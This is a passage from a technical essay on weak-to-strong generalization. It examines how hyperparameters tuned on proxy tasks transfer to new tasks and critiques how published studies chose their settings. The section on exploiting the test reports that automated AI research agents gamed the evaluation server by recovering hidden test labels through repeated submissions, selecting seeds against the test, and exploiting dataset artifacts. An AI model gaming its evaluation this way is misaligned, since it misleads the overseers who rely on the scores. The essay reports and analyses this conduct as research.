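|---|---|---|
| Weak label is right | 80% | 65% |
| Student's belief is right | 70% | 85% |
| The two disagree | 38% | 39.5% |
| Accuracy if the weak label prevails | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy if the student's belief prevails | 70% | 85% |

On the proxy, the weak label is right and the student's belief wrong on 24% of questions (0.8 × 0.3), while the reverse is true on 14% (0.2 × 0.7). The experimenter therefore freezes a setting that follows the weak label. That setting scores 65% on the target, where another would have scored 85%. Testing on a thousand more proxies of the same kind would only make the experimenter more confident in the same setting, even though it is the wrong one for the target.

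The overseer couldn't detect the reversal from the rate of disagreement, which is almost the same on both tasks. Swapping the two reliabilities doesn't change this rate. A supervisor at 85% and a student at 65% would also disagree on 39.5% of the target questions, but then following the weak label would be the better choice.

### Estimating reliability without labels

The experimenter could instead freeze the rule "follow the source with the higher estimated reliability". With good estimates, this rule scores 80% on the proxy and 85% on the target, but reliability is hard to estimate on a task without correct labels.

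Two sources aren't enough, but three can be. Convert each source's accuracy p into u = 2p − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If sources 1 and 2 err independently, then

2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = u₁ × u₂

Call the left-hand side A₁₂. Three sources have three such agreement figures, which the overseer can measure without labels, and it follows that

u₁² = A₁₂ × A₁₃ / A₂₃

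Suppose a third model is right on 75% of the target questions. The student agrees with the supervisor on 60.5% of questions and with the third model on 67.5%, while the supervisor and the third model agree on 57.5%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.21, 0.35 and 0.15. For the student, u = √(0.21 × 0.35 / 0.15) = 0.7, so its estimated accuracy is (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 85%, which is correct. The same calculation gives 65% for the supervisor.

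Label models, which combine several weak supervisors, also infer reliability from agreement. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) notes that these models assume conditional independence, meaning that the sources err independently given the correct answer. The simple formula above also requires each source to be equally accurate whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". Because the formula gives only the square of u, not its sign, the overseer must assume that the sources do better than chance.

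Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the third model is a close relative of the supervisor that is also right 65% of the time and agrees with it on 90% of questions. The formula then estimates the supervisor's accuracy at about 95% and the student's at about 62%, because it treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. The rule therefore follows the supervisor and scores 65% again.

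Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain that theories of random label noise are a poor guide here because a supervisor model gets certain inputs wrong rather than making errors at random. They assume instead that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, it can't copy the supervisor's mistake on one example without contradicting correct labels on many others. An experimenter can look for this pattern on proxy tasks, where the wrong labels are known, but has to assume that it also holds on the target.

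Li and Cai show that an overseer without correct labels may be unable to tell whether training the student helps, however much unlabelled data it has. They study a student that learns by a fixed linear method and construct two worlds with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the other, the student does better, with 8.25 against 11.25. Any method that predicts whether training helps without using correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

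They also show that the missing information is limited. When the overseer chooses how to weight k supervisors, the number of correct labels needed depends on at most k − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is. A few carefully checked target answers could therefore help more than many extra proxies, although the experiment would then no longer withhold all target labels.

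### Formulas for the best penalty or stopping time

If theory gave a formula for the best setting in terms of quantities an overseer can measure, the experimenter could freeze that formula instead of a number. Recent weak-to-strong theory contains formulas for the best setting, but only for simplified models, and they depend on properties of the target task that the overseer may not know.

General error bounds don't identify a best setting. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. As disagreement grows, the bound allows a larger improvement or a larger deterioration.

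Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, allows more precise answers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that both use it, with Gaussian inputs and large numbers of dimensions and examples. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance times the ratio of dimensions to training examples. The student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor used a smaller penalty than this and the student's own penalty falls within a certain range. When the student has fewer examples than dimensions, that range has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and in some cases no penalty is suitable.

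Their error formula becomes very simple in one special case. Let the supervisor use no penalty and have more examples than dimensions, and let the student have unlimited weak labels. If the true signal has a mean square of 1 and the supervisor's mean squared error (apart from noise) is E, a short calculation gives

best student penalty = E, and resulting student error = E / (1 + E)

The penalty makes the student divide the supervisor's predictions by 1 + E, which shrinks the errors along with the signal.

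Suppose the supervisor's error E is 0.5 on the proxy. The best penalty is then 0.5, and it reduces the student's error to 0.33. On a target where E is 0.1, the best penalty is 0.1, and the student's error is 0.091. Keeping the proxy's penalty of 0.5 on that target gives the student an error of 0.156, which is worse than the supervisor's 0.1.

Freezing the formula would avoid this if the overseer knew E. The mean square of the weak predictions is the signal's mean square plus E, so the overseer can't calculate E from it without knowing the signal's mean square. If the total is 1.5, the signal could contribute 1 and E 0.5, or the signal 1.4 and E 0.1. The best penalty is the ratio of E to the signal's mean square, which is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.07 in the second.

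The best penalty can also depend on the target function's smoothness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study ridge regression on random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen transformations of the input. They assume that the strength of the features falls off as a power law with exponent α, and that a number r describes how smooth the target is. When the supervisor's error comes mainly from fitting noise, and the student has enough features and weak labels, their results imply that the best penalty per example scales as

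n^(−α / (1 + 2α × min(r, 1)))

where n is the number of examples that trained the supervisor. With α = 2 and n = 10,000, a rough target (r = 0.25) calls for a penalty of about 0.0001 and a smooth one (r = 1) for about 0.025, ignoring constant factors. The supervisor's error doesn't appear in the formula, so even a perfect estimate of it would not fix the penalty. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the supervisor was optimally tuned, no choice of student settings makes the error fall at a faster rate as n grows.

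Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) finds that in a linear model early stopping performs nearly as well as the best ridge penalty, and that the best stopping time depends on the amount of data and the signal-to-noise ratio.

For a two-layer network with plentiful data, the early stopping time in *From Linear to Nonlinear* is at most of order

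(number of filters) / (learning rate × frequency of easy patterns × their strength²)

The easy patterns are those that the supervisor can also learn. Here too, the supervisor's error doesn't appear explicitly. Whether to stop early depends on the amount of data. In a simulation with a supervisor at 85.1% accuracy, students trained to convergence on 2,000 weak labels ended up more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, accuracy came close to 100% early in training and then fell. An experimenter who tuned on the smaller dataset could settle on training to convergence and lose most of the gain on the larger one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a case in which the gain depends only on the number of weak labels, because the supervisor and student are otherwise identical.

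Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a stopping time that does include the supervisor's error:

T = [ln m + ln(1/E)] / σ²

Here m is the number of neurons in the supervisor, E is its mean squared error, and σ² is the rate at which the student learns patterns as complex as the target. Stopping at T reduces the student's error to the order of E², and no stopping time achieves a better order.

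The result applies to two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. The student is infinitely wide, the supervisor has learned as well as its width allows, and the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The target is a single wave pattern on that sphere, and the pattern's degree measures how fine it is. The result relies on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for this model, although their simulations match it closely.

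The supervisor's error has little effect on T because T depends on it only logarithmically. The target's degree matters far more. In d dimensions, σ² is of order d^(−(k+1)) for a target of degree k, so in 20 dimensions a degree-4 target takes roughly 400 times as long to learn as a degree-2 target.

Suppose the experimenter tunes the stopping time on a degree-2 proxy and tests on a degree-4 target, using a supervisor with d⁵ neurons for both. Oliveira and Paquette's theorems give these errors, up to constant factors:

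| Task | Supervisor | Student stopped after learning degree 2 | Student stopped after learning degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, degree 2 | d⁻³ | d⁻⁶ | d⁻⁵ |
| Target, degree 4 | d⁻¹ | 1 | d⁻² |

The earlier stop is better on the proxy, so the experimenter freezes it. On the target, it ends training when the student has learned almost nothing, and the student does far worse than its supervisor. With the later stop, the student would have beaten its supervisor on both tasks.

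Stopping too late is less harmful in this model, because the student's error only rises back to about the supervisor's. If the targets are likely to be more complex than the proxies, this is a reason to choose the longest training time that still works well on the proxies. This isn't a safe general rule, though, because some overtrained students in the experiments in *From Linear to Nonlinear* ended up less accurate than their supervisors.

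## How published weak-to-strong studies chose their settings

Burns and colleagues tuned their language experiments on eight datasets, far too few proxy tasks for a useful worst-case guarantee. They kept other datasets, and their largest model, for testing. Of the studies described here, theirs comes closest to the full procedure, though the way they reported the results hides part of the benefit.

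### Eight datasets for tuning and fourteen for testing

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, which they numbered in random order and did not name in their plots, for confidentiality. In an appendix, they explain that they tuned the settings of their methods only on smaller models and only on datasets 5 to 12. This left 14 datasets and the full GPT-4 model for testing, so their language results fall into four groups:

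| | Smaller students | Full GPT-4 as student |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets 5 to 12 | Used for tuning | Tests whether settings carry over to a larger model |
| The other 14 datasets | Tests whether settings carry over to new tasks | Tests both at once |

The last group is the most informative, because a real overseer would face a new task and a new model together.

The held-out datasets also guard against choosing a method that did well by luck. The appendix lists about ten alternatives to the confidence loss that gave little or no improvement, including stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging the model's weights over training, and losses designed for noisy labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge scoring students against the correct answers many times while developing methods, but they kept GPT-4 and "about half of NLP tasks" out of this throughout the project, so the confidence loss had a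 fair test on those tasks. The alternatives had a weaker test, since the researchers did not fully tune each one and note that some might work with better settings.

The two descriptions of the split don't quite agree, because 14 of 22 datasets is 64%, which is more than "about half". This may only be loose wording, or the researchers may have tuned on eight datasets but looked at scores on a few more while developing methods. Datasets 1 and 4 were not among the eight but appear repeatedly in the paper's detailed analyses, so they may have been among these extra datasets. If the researchers did look at extra datasets, the number that influenced no choice could be closer to 10 than to 14.

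Readers also can't check whether related datasets ended up on the same side of the split, because the plots identify datasets only by number. Four of the 22 datasets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. If the eight tuning datasets were drawn at random, there is an 85% chance that those four were split between tuning and testing. Two other datasets both involve classifying a short text as positive or negative, and a random draw would separate them about half the time. Some of the 14 held-out datasets are therefore probably closely related to the tuning datasets, which makes them easier tests of transfer.

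Burns and colleagues used the correct labels on all 22 datasets to check whether "yes" and "no" were balanced, so holding out some datasets does not address this use of labels. Whenever one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples until the two were equally common. This ensured that the threshold in the confidence loss, which splits predictions evenly between the two answers, suited every dataset. They report that the threshold made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models but improved results significantly in a few cases.

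### Results that mix tuned and held-out datasets

Burns and colleagues' best-known result on the confidence loss is a rise in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. That median covers all 22 datasets, including the eight used for tuning, and they never report separate averages for those eight and the other 14.

The median over all 22 datasets is weak evidence of how the method performs on the 14 held-out ones. At least 11 datasets must score at or above the median, and all eight tuning datasets could be among them, so a median of 80% guarantees a score of at least 80% on only three held-out datasets. In an extreme case, the method could score 90% on all eight tuning datasets, 80% on four held-out ones and 20% on the other ten. The overall median would then be 80%, but the held-out median would be 20%.

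The real results are unlikely to be so lopsided. Burns and colleagues plot all 22 datasets separately in the appendix and report that the confidence loss improves performance dramatically on most of them. "Most" means at least 12, so at least four of the datasets with dramatic improvements were held out. A reader could estimate the held-out median from the plots, but Burns and colleagues could have settled the question by printing two numbers.

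The paper's closer analyses rely heavily on the tuning datasets. Its main figure on the confidence loss shows eight datasets (1, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12), which the caption calls a representative sample. Six of them are tuning datasets. A random sample of eight would contain about three on average, and six or more less than 1% of the time. The paper uses the same eight datasets to illustrate how students overfit to weak labels during training. Tuning datasets also make up seven of the eight plotted for an experiment that trains only a linear classifier on the student's frozen activations, and seven of the nine in a test of what happens when the student can trivially copy the supervisor.

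These figures may omit datasets 13 to 22 simply because researchers tend to analyse the datasets they already have running. But those datasets are more informative about how the confidence loss behaves on an unfamiliar task.

The appendix also omits the candidate values used in tuning and the method for combining scores from the eight datasets. The researchers capped the weight of the confidence loss at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, but gave no reason for either number. If they kept GPT-4 out of tuning, as they describe, the 0.75 must have come from tuning on somewhat smaller students or from an educated guess.

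The final step of the procedure compares the tuned method with an untuned default and with an oracle-tuned score. The paper fully provides only the first comparison, with plain training on weak labels as the default. It reports an oracle-tuned score for the stopping point, which is 10 points higher than the score from stopping by weak labels. This gap is in effect the transfer loss of a fixed selection rule. The paper reports no oracle-tuned score for the weight of the confidence loss, so we can't tell how much better a different weight would have done on the held-out tasks.

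### Chess and reward modelling

The statement about tuning on eight datasets appears in the description of the language experiments. Burns and colleagues also give settings for their chess puzzles and for reward modelling, but not how they chose them:

| | Language | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Examples per batch | 32 | 32 | 220 |
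| Early stopping | By weak labels | None | None |
| Data used for tuning | Datasets 5 to 12, smaller models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Best method reported | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Generative fine-tuning |

The number of epochs limits how closely the student imitates its supervisor, and it varies fivefold across the three domains. There may be good reasons for this. In chess, for example, the student may need more training because it has to produce a move rather than choose between two answers. But chess and reward modelling each had only one task, so the number of epochs could not be chosen on a different task in the same domain.

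In a smaller experiment on image recognition, an older classifier called AlexNet supervised two students. The researchers trained one for 20 epochs and the other for five, again without explaining why. The first recovered 58% of its performance gap and the second 42%. The results show that weak-to-strong generalization occurs for images, but a comparison between the two students would be hard to interpret.

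The last row of the table matters more than the epochs. Bootstrapping trains a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, so that the gap at each step is small. It clearly helped on chess, where Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Generative fine-tuning first trains the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, ignoring which answer people preferred, and then trains it on weak labels. It raised PGR on reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points.

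The paper's summary chart compares plain training with the best method in each domain. For chess and reward modelling, the researchers chose that method by scoring the candidates against the correct answers for the same task, so the choice of method was oracle tuning even if every setting was fixed in advance. An overseer who had tried all the methods on language tasks would have picked the confidence loss and had no reason to prefer bootstrapping for chess. Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept and state that none works consistently in all settings.

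### The same settings for 25 datasets

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It trained on the 22 original datasets, a second version of one of them, and two new ones. It used the same learning rates, batch size, epoch limit and confidence weight for every dataset.

EleutherAI handled its data much as a real overseer could. It split each dataset into four parts: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, one with weak labels to decide when to stop, and one with correct labels for the final test. The test answers therefore didn't affect when training stopped. Some thresholds were also set automatically, without correct labels. In one variant, the student trained only on examples it was still unsure about, with the median confidence of the weak labels as the cut-off.

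EleutherAI used a weight of 0.5 for the confidence loss throughout. It does not explain this choice, but Burns and colleagues used the same value for all except their largest students. If EleutherAI took the value from them, the experiment is a small test of a frozen setting. It tests transfer to new models much more than to new tasks, since nearly all the datasets are the same.

EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets it kept in its results. A one-sided t-test of whether the average difference was above zero gave p = .135. A one-sided Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = .079. Neither result reaches the usual threshold of .05.

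These p-values look high for a method that won on 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were a fair coin toss, 16 or more wins would occur only 1.3% of the time. The confidence loss probably won by a little most of the time and sometimes lost by more. An experimenter who wanted the method to help as often as possible would freeze its weight at 0.5, but would have less reason to if the goal were a higher average gain. The win count somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the datasets are versions of the same SciQ science questions and are hardly independent. The original results had also suggested that the confidence loss would make little difference at these model sizes.

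EleutherAI chose the settings of its other methods less strictly. It trained simple classifiers (probes) on the student's internal activations, then used the probes to make predictions or to filter or replace the weak labels. One type of probe assigns the majority label among the k most similar examples, with k = 50. Another is logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 on large coefficients. The researchers varied both numbers and the layer that supplied the activations, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the weak labels. They found no combination obviously better than the one they had used. Raising k above 50 kept improving accuracy on some datasets but steadily lowered it on most.

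This search used correct answers from the same datasets on which EleutherAI reported its results, so it was oracle tuning, although it made one choice for all datasets. In this case that strengthens the conclusion, because oracle tuning favours the method being tuned and the probes still did worse than plain weak-to-strong training. With frozen settings, a negative result might have been due to the values chosen.

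These uneven results led EleutherAI to call for a "validation set" for overseers of superhuman models, and its own experiments show why one is needed. EleutherAI could use weak labels to decide when to stop training, but it needed the correct answers in the fourth part of each dataset to tell whether the confidence loss had helped.

### Methods developed on chat and moved to maths and code

The automated researchers in Wen and colleagues (2026) had far more access to test scores. Nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, searched for ways to train a four-billion-parameter student on labels from a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The task was chat preferences, a kind of reward modelling. The agents had no correct labels in their workspaces, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR.

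The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents' score is an impressive search result, but it doesn't estimate how the method would do on a new task, because chat preferences were a proxy task in the procedure's terms and 0.97 is the winning score on the task used to pick the winner. The human baseline also came from much less search. Wen and colleagues plot the agents' best PGR against hours of work, which is close to the curve that Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend for offline reinforcement learning, but they show the human result as a single point.

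The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on two tasks that had not been used to develop them. In the first, the model judges whether solutions to maths problems are correct, and in the second, whether computer code is correct. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse.

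Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's answers before any training, which are much less accurate for code than for maths. The method's success on chat and maths did not indicate that it would fail on code, a reversal of the kind the two-source model illustrated.

In this test the researchers could retune the settings on the new tasks, but could not add or remove parts of the method. The test therefore shows whether the methods transfer, but not how they would have scored with the settings frozen from chat. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 could be higher than an overseer would get, because the overseer would have no correct answers for a second round of tuning. Wen and colleagues do not report which labels guided this tuning or how many configurations they tried. Running each method once with its chat settings before retuning it would have measured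 the transfer loss with little extra work.

It is also hard to separate a method from its settings. One of the agents' methods trains the student on the half of the examples whose weak labels best match the student's internal representation of the data. It ranks the examples by four signals, three of which have adjustable weights. The rules for the new tasks would forbid removing one of the signals, but setting its weight to zero has the same effect. Another method trains for two epochs on the half of the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. A third softens the labels of the 40% of examples from which the student seems to learn least. An agent chose each of these numbers while it could see PGR on the chat test, and all of them affect how far the student imitates its supervisor, which is the kind of setting that theory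 gives most reason to distrust on a new task.

A trial at larger scale was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset on the helpfulness of chat answers. The best of several configurations improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so a single configuration fixed in advance would probably have looked no better. They blame the first step of the method, in which the untrained model chooses between two answers with a single word. Its preferences were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels, and the researchers suspect that letting it reason first might help.

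The two accounts of this trial differ on which method the researchers tried. According to Anthropic's summary, it was the agents' most effective one. In the full study, it is a method that infers how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat, well below the best score of 0.97. If the full study is right, the most effective method has not been tried on a production model.

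### How the agents exploited the test

The agents also raised their scores without improving supervision. One trained students with many random seeds, kept the student that scored best on the test, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Wen and colleagues also found that agents used repeated submissions to recover some of the hidden test labels. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and did the same things.

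Other exploits relied on patterns in the datasets. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so the student could do well without the supervisor. On code, several language models had written the solutions, and an agent worked out how to group the solutions by model and which groups were more often correct. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortcuts, for instance by making correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

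These shortcuts passed a check that many researchers would have trusted. Each task had a second test set, deliberately different from the training data. In maths, the agents worked with one large collection of problems and the second test used problems from a well-known competition. In code, the second test used harder problems. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and code data also scored well on these second tests, presumably because the researchers had built both test sets in the same way. Harder questions of the same kind are not a new task, so a setting or method that depends on how the dataset was made can pass both tests.

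Because of these shortcuts, the researchers chose chat preferences for the main search and kept maths and code for testing transfer. The agents developed the transferred methods on chat, so they did not design them around the maths and code shortcuts. But the two transfer tasks are still imperfect targets, because a high score on a task that a model can solve without its supervisor is weaker evidence that the student learned well from weak labels.

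Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They also recommend letting agents search across several domains, which would amount to using varied proxy tasks. Freezing the settings before the final test would complete the procedure.

### Fixed values in later papers

Later papers usually have fewer resources than these studies, and often describe their settings in a few lines. The following four are a small sample, not a survey:

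- Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student use its own answers on questions it probably knows.
- *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) trains students from hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining.
- *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weak model's confidence to weight examples when training a stronger model on preferences.
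- *From Linear to Nonlinear* includes simulations that accompany its theorems on early stopping.

| Paper | Settings given | Origin given with them | Where the same values apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | 2 epochs, batches of 32, four settings of the new method | OpenAI's public code for the standard settings, none for the other four | Three tasks, two supervisors |
| *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | 1 epoch | Burns and colleagues | All models |
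| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | 5 epochs, learning rate of 0.000005 for students | A list of values | Three preference-training methods and their confidence-weighted versions |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Batches of 256, learning rate of 0.1 | A list of values | Three amounts of weakly labelled data |

All of these values are fixed across tasks, but they were not necessarily frozen before testing. Researchers may have copied them from earlier work, chosen them on other tasks, or tried several on the test tasks and kept the best on average. The list of settings would look the same in each case. A paper could therefore report using one weight for every task and still overstate its result, as the proxy mean did in the worked example.

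This hardly matters for a simulation such as the one in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, which aims to show that an effect predicted by a theorem occurs rather than to show that one method is better than another. With the learning rate and batch size unchanged, a student trained on only 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly but did no better than its supervisor on new examples, as the theory predicts.

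Copying a value from an earlier paper avoids tuning on the new test tasks, but the value may have a different effect there. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains every model for one epoch to limit overfitting, citing Burns and colleagues. They used one epoch only for reward modelling, gave no reason for it, and found that when the gap between models was large, students often began to overfit well before the epoch ended. The newer paper trains its students on 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons per dataset, so one epoch may also be a very different amount of training than in the earlier study.

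Training every checkpoint for one epoch could affect the paper's main comparison, which covers 317 checkpoints of one seven-billion-parameter model and 154 of another of similar size. If a barely pretrained checkpoint needs more than one epoch to learn the task and a fully pretrained one needs less, part of the difference between them comes from the fixed setting rather than from pretraining. There is no obvious way to check this without the test set, because the paper splits each dataset into only three parts, for training with correct labels, weak supervision and testing.

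*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* also works with preference data but trains for five epochs. The two papers use different training methods, so both numbers could be reasonable, but a fivefold difference leaves researchers without a standard value to copy. During an initial stage of training on preferred answers, the second paper also cuts the number of examples each processor handles at once from 16 to 4 for models above seven billion parameters. Memory limits often force such changes. Unless something else compensates, the larger models then make four times as many updates per epoch, so a comparison across model sizes also compares settings.

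Studies with several weak supervisors must also set the weight given to each one. Li and Cai observe that researchers typically set these weights by hand or by a rule of thumb. Their theory determines how many correct labels are needed to choose the weights well, but it covers only students whose step size, stopping time and penalty do not depend on the labels. Retuning those settings for each mixture of supervisors would break the theory's assumptions.

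### A method that learns from another task's correct labels

Of the four papers in the table, the one by Lang and colleagues comes closest to using correct labels from one task to help with another. They first train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, using correct answers from ARC, a set of school science questions. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if this probability is above 0.8, and otherwise on the weak label blended with the labels of similar questions. The 0.8 threshold is one of the four new settings. The others control how much of the original weak label is kept in the blend (0.9), how strongly the blend favours the most similar questions (0.1), and how much weight the probability estimate has in the training loss (1).

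With these values, a student with 14 billion parameters beat plain training and five other methods on all three target tasks, under both a GPT-2 supervisor and a larger one with 1.8 billion parameters. Here are the PGRs, in per cent, for plain training, the confidence loss and the new method:

| Supervisor and task | Plain training | Confidence loss | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ (science) | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
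| GPT-2, BoolQ (reading) | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA (common sense) | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
| 1.8B model, SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| 1.8B model, BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| 1.8B model, CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

One configuration won in all six cases, which is encouraging, but Lang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the four values. If they tried several on these three tasks, the new method had an advantage over the methods run with default settings. On BoolQ, with the same student, the confidence loss did far worse than plain training when the supervisor was GPT-2 and far better with the other supervisor. Its weight is a fixed number, usually 0.5, and a lower weight might well have prevented the poor result with GPT-2. Part of the new method's lead there could come from this mismatch between the weight and the supervisor.

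The choice of task that supplies the correct labels could also have leaked information. Lang and colleagues tried two alternatives to ARC with the larger supervisor. Across the three tasks, accuracy ranged from 89.8% to 90.7% on SciQ, against 88.1% for plain training, and from 83.0% to 83.4% on BoolQ, against 80.9%. Even if they picked ARC after seeing these scores, the choice could have raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

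They also tested how well an estimate of what the student knows, trained on ARC, works on other tasks. They measured the chance that a question the student can answer gets a higher estimate than one it can't, so 50% is no better than guessing. The estimate scored 89% on SciQ, 79% on BoolQ and 80% on CosmosQA, the three tasks in the main experiment. It scored 64% on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it scored 48%, although an estimate trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%. If an overseer used the ARC-trained estimate on GSM8K with the same threshold of 0.8, the student would replace weak labels with its own answers on questions chosen no better than at random.

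## Experiments on carrying settings from one task to another

The weak-to-strong studies described so far give little direct evidence about transfer loss, because they rarely compare a frozen setting with the best setting for each task. Researchers in drug design, tabular data, image classification and reinforcement learning have run much more direct tests of how well settings carry over.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to weak-to-strong training. None of their models learned from a weaker model's labels, so none could overfit to a supervisor's mistakes, and few of the tuned settings were meant to limit imitation. A loss of two points in image classification therefore doesn't predict the same loss in a weak-to-strong experiment. The experiments are more useful as tests of the general approach under easier conditions. If settings carry over badly without a supervisor's errors, there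 is little reason to expect them to carry over better when many of the labels are wrong.

### Transfer matrices

A transfer matrix records the cost of borrowing settings from each task in turn. The experimenter finds the best configuration on task i, runs it on task j, and subtracts its score from the best score that any candidate reaches on task j. If cᵢ is the best configuration on task i, the entry in row i and column j is

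(highest s(c, j) among the candidates) − s(cᵢ, j)

Each entry is the transfer loss with a single proxy task, and the entries on the diagonal are zero. In the earlier worked example, proxy tasks A and C did best with a confidence weight of 0.5, and B and D with 0.75. Their transfer matrix is:

| Tuned on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Loss on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
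| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

A setting tuned on task A or C loses nothing on the other, and the same is true of B and D. An experimenter might therefore look for what each pair has in common instead of averaging over all four tasks. The matrix is not symmetric. A setting tuned on B loses 0.30 on C, while one tuned on C loses only 0.15 on B, because the score on C falls more steeply away from its best setting.

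### Settings for designing molecules

Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026), in *PMO-Dock*, calculated transfer matrices for four methods of designing drug-like molecules. Their score comes mainly from docking software, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The benchmark has 25 tasks in three categories:

- In hit generation, the method proposes molecules from scratch, and its score is the share that bind strongly enough and meet some chemical requirements.
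- In lead optimisation, it has to improve a given molecule while staying similar to it.
- In specificity, it looks for a molecule that binds strongly to one site and weakly to another.

The researchers tuned on 11 of the tasks and kept 14 for the final test. They rescaled the scores to make the categories comparable, then calculated the matrices on the 11 tuning tasks.

Three of the methods (Saturn, GenMol and ChemLlama) lost more performance when their settings came from a task in another category than when they came from one in the same category. For the fourth, Genetic-guided GFN, the category made little difference. This may mean the method is robust, but a wrong choice of settings also does less harm when there are fewer to choose from, and its main search had only nine configurations, compared with 16 for Saturn, 64 for ChemLlama and 120 for GenMol.

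Simonyan and colleagues also ran, in effect, leave-one-task-out estimation. They chose settings for each task using the other tuning tasks in its category, then compared the score with the one from settings tuned on the task itself. Each pair of numbers below gives the average score with borrowed settings, followed by the average with each task's own best settings.

| Method | Hit generation | Lead optimisation | Specificity |
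|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0.63 / 0.65 | 8.23 / 8.54 | 3.98 / 3.98 |
| GenMol | 0.14 / 0.19 | 9.44 / 10.13 | 2.63 / 3.71 |
| Genetic-guided GFN | 0.17 / 0.20 | 8.44 / 9.12 | 2.05 / 2.41 |
| ChemLlama | 0.41 / 0.48 | 8.99 / 10.47 | 4.09 / 5.81 |

Saturn loses about 3% of its score on hit generation, while GenMol and ChemLlama each lose almost 30% on specificity. The second number in each pair is somewhat too high because it is the best of up to 120 noisy results, and the lead and specificity scores are averages of only three runs. Specificity has only two tuning tasks, so the settings for each came from a single proxy.

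These losses are large enough to change which method looks best. On lead optimisation, ChemLlama scores highest when settings are tuned on each task, but GenMol does when they are borrowed. On specificity, borrowing settings shrinks ChemLlama's advantage over Saturn from 46% to 3%. Someone who has to borrow settings for a new task might therefore not see the clear winner that a researcher who tuned on every task would have reported.

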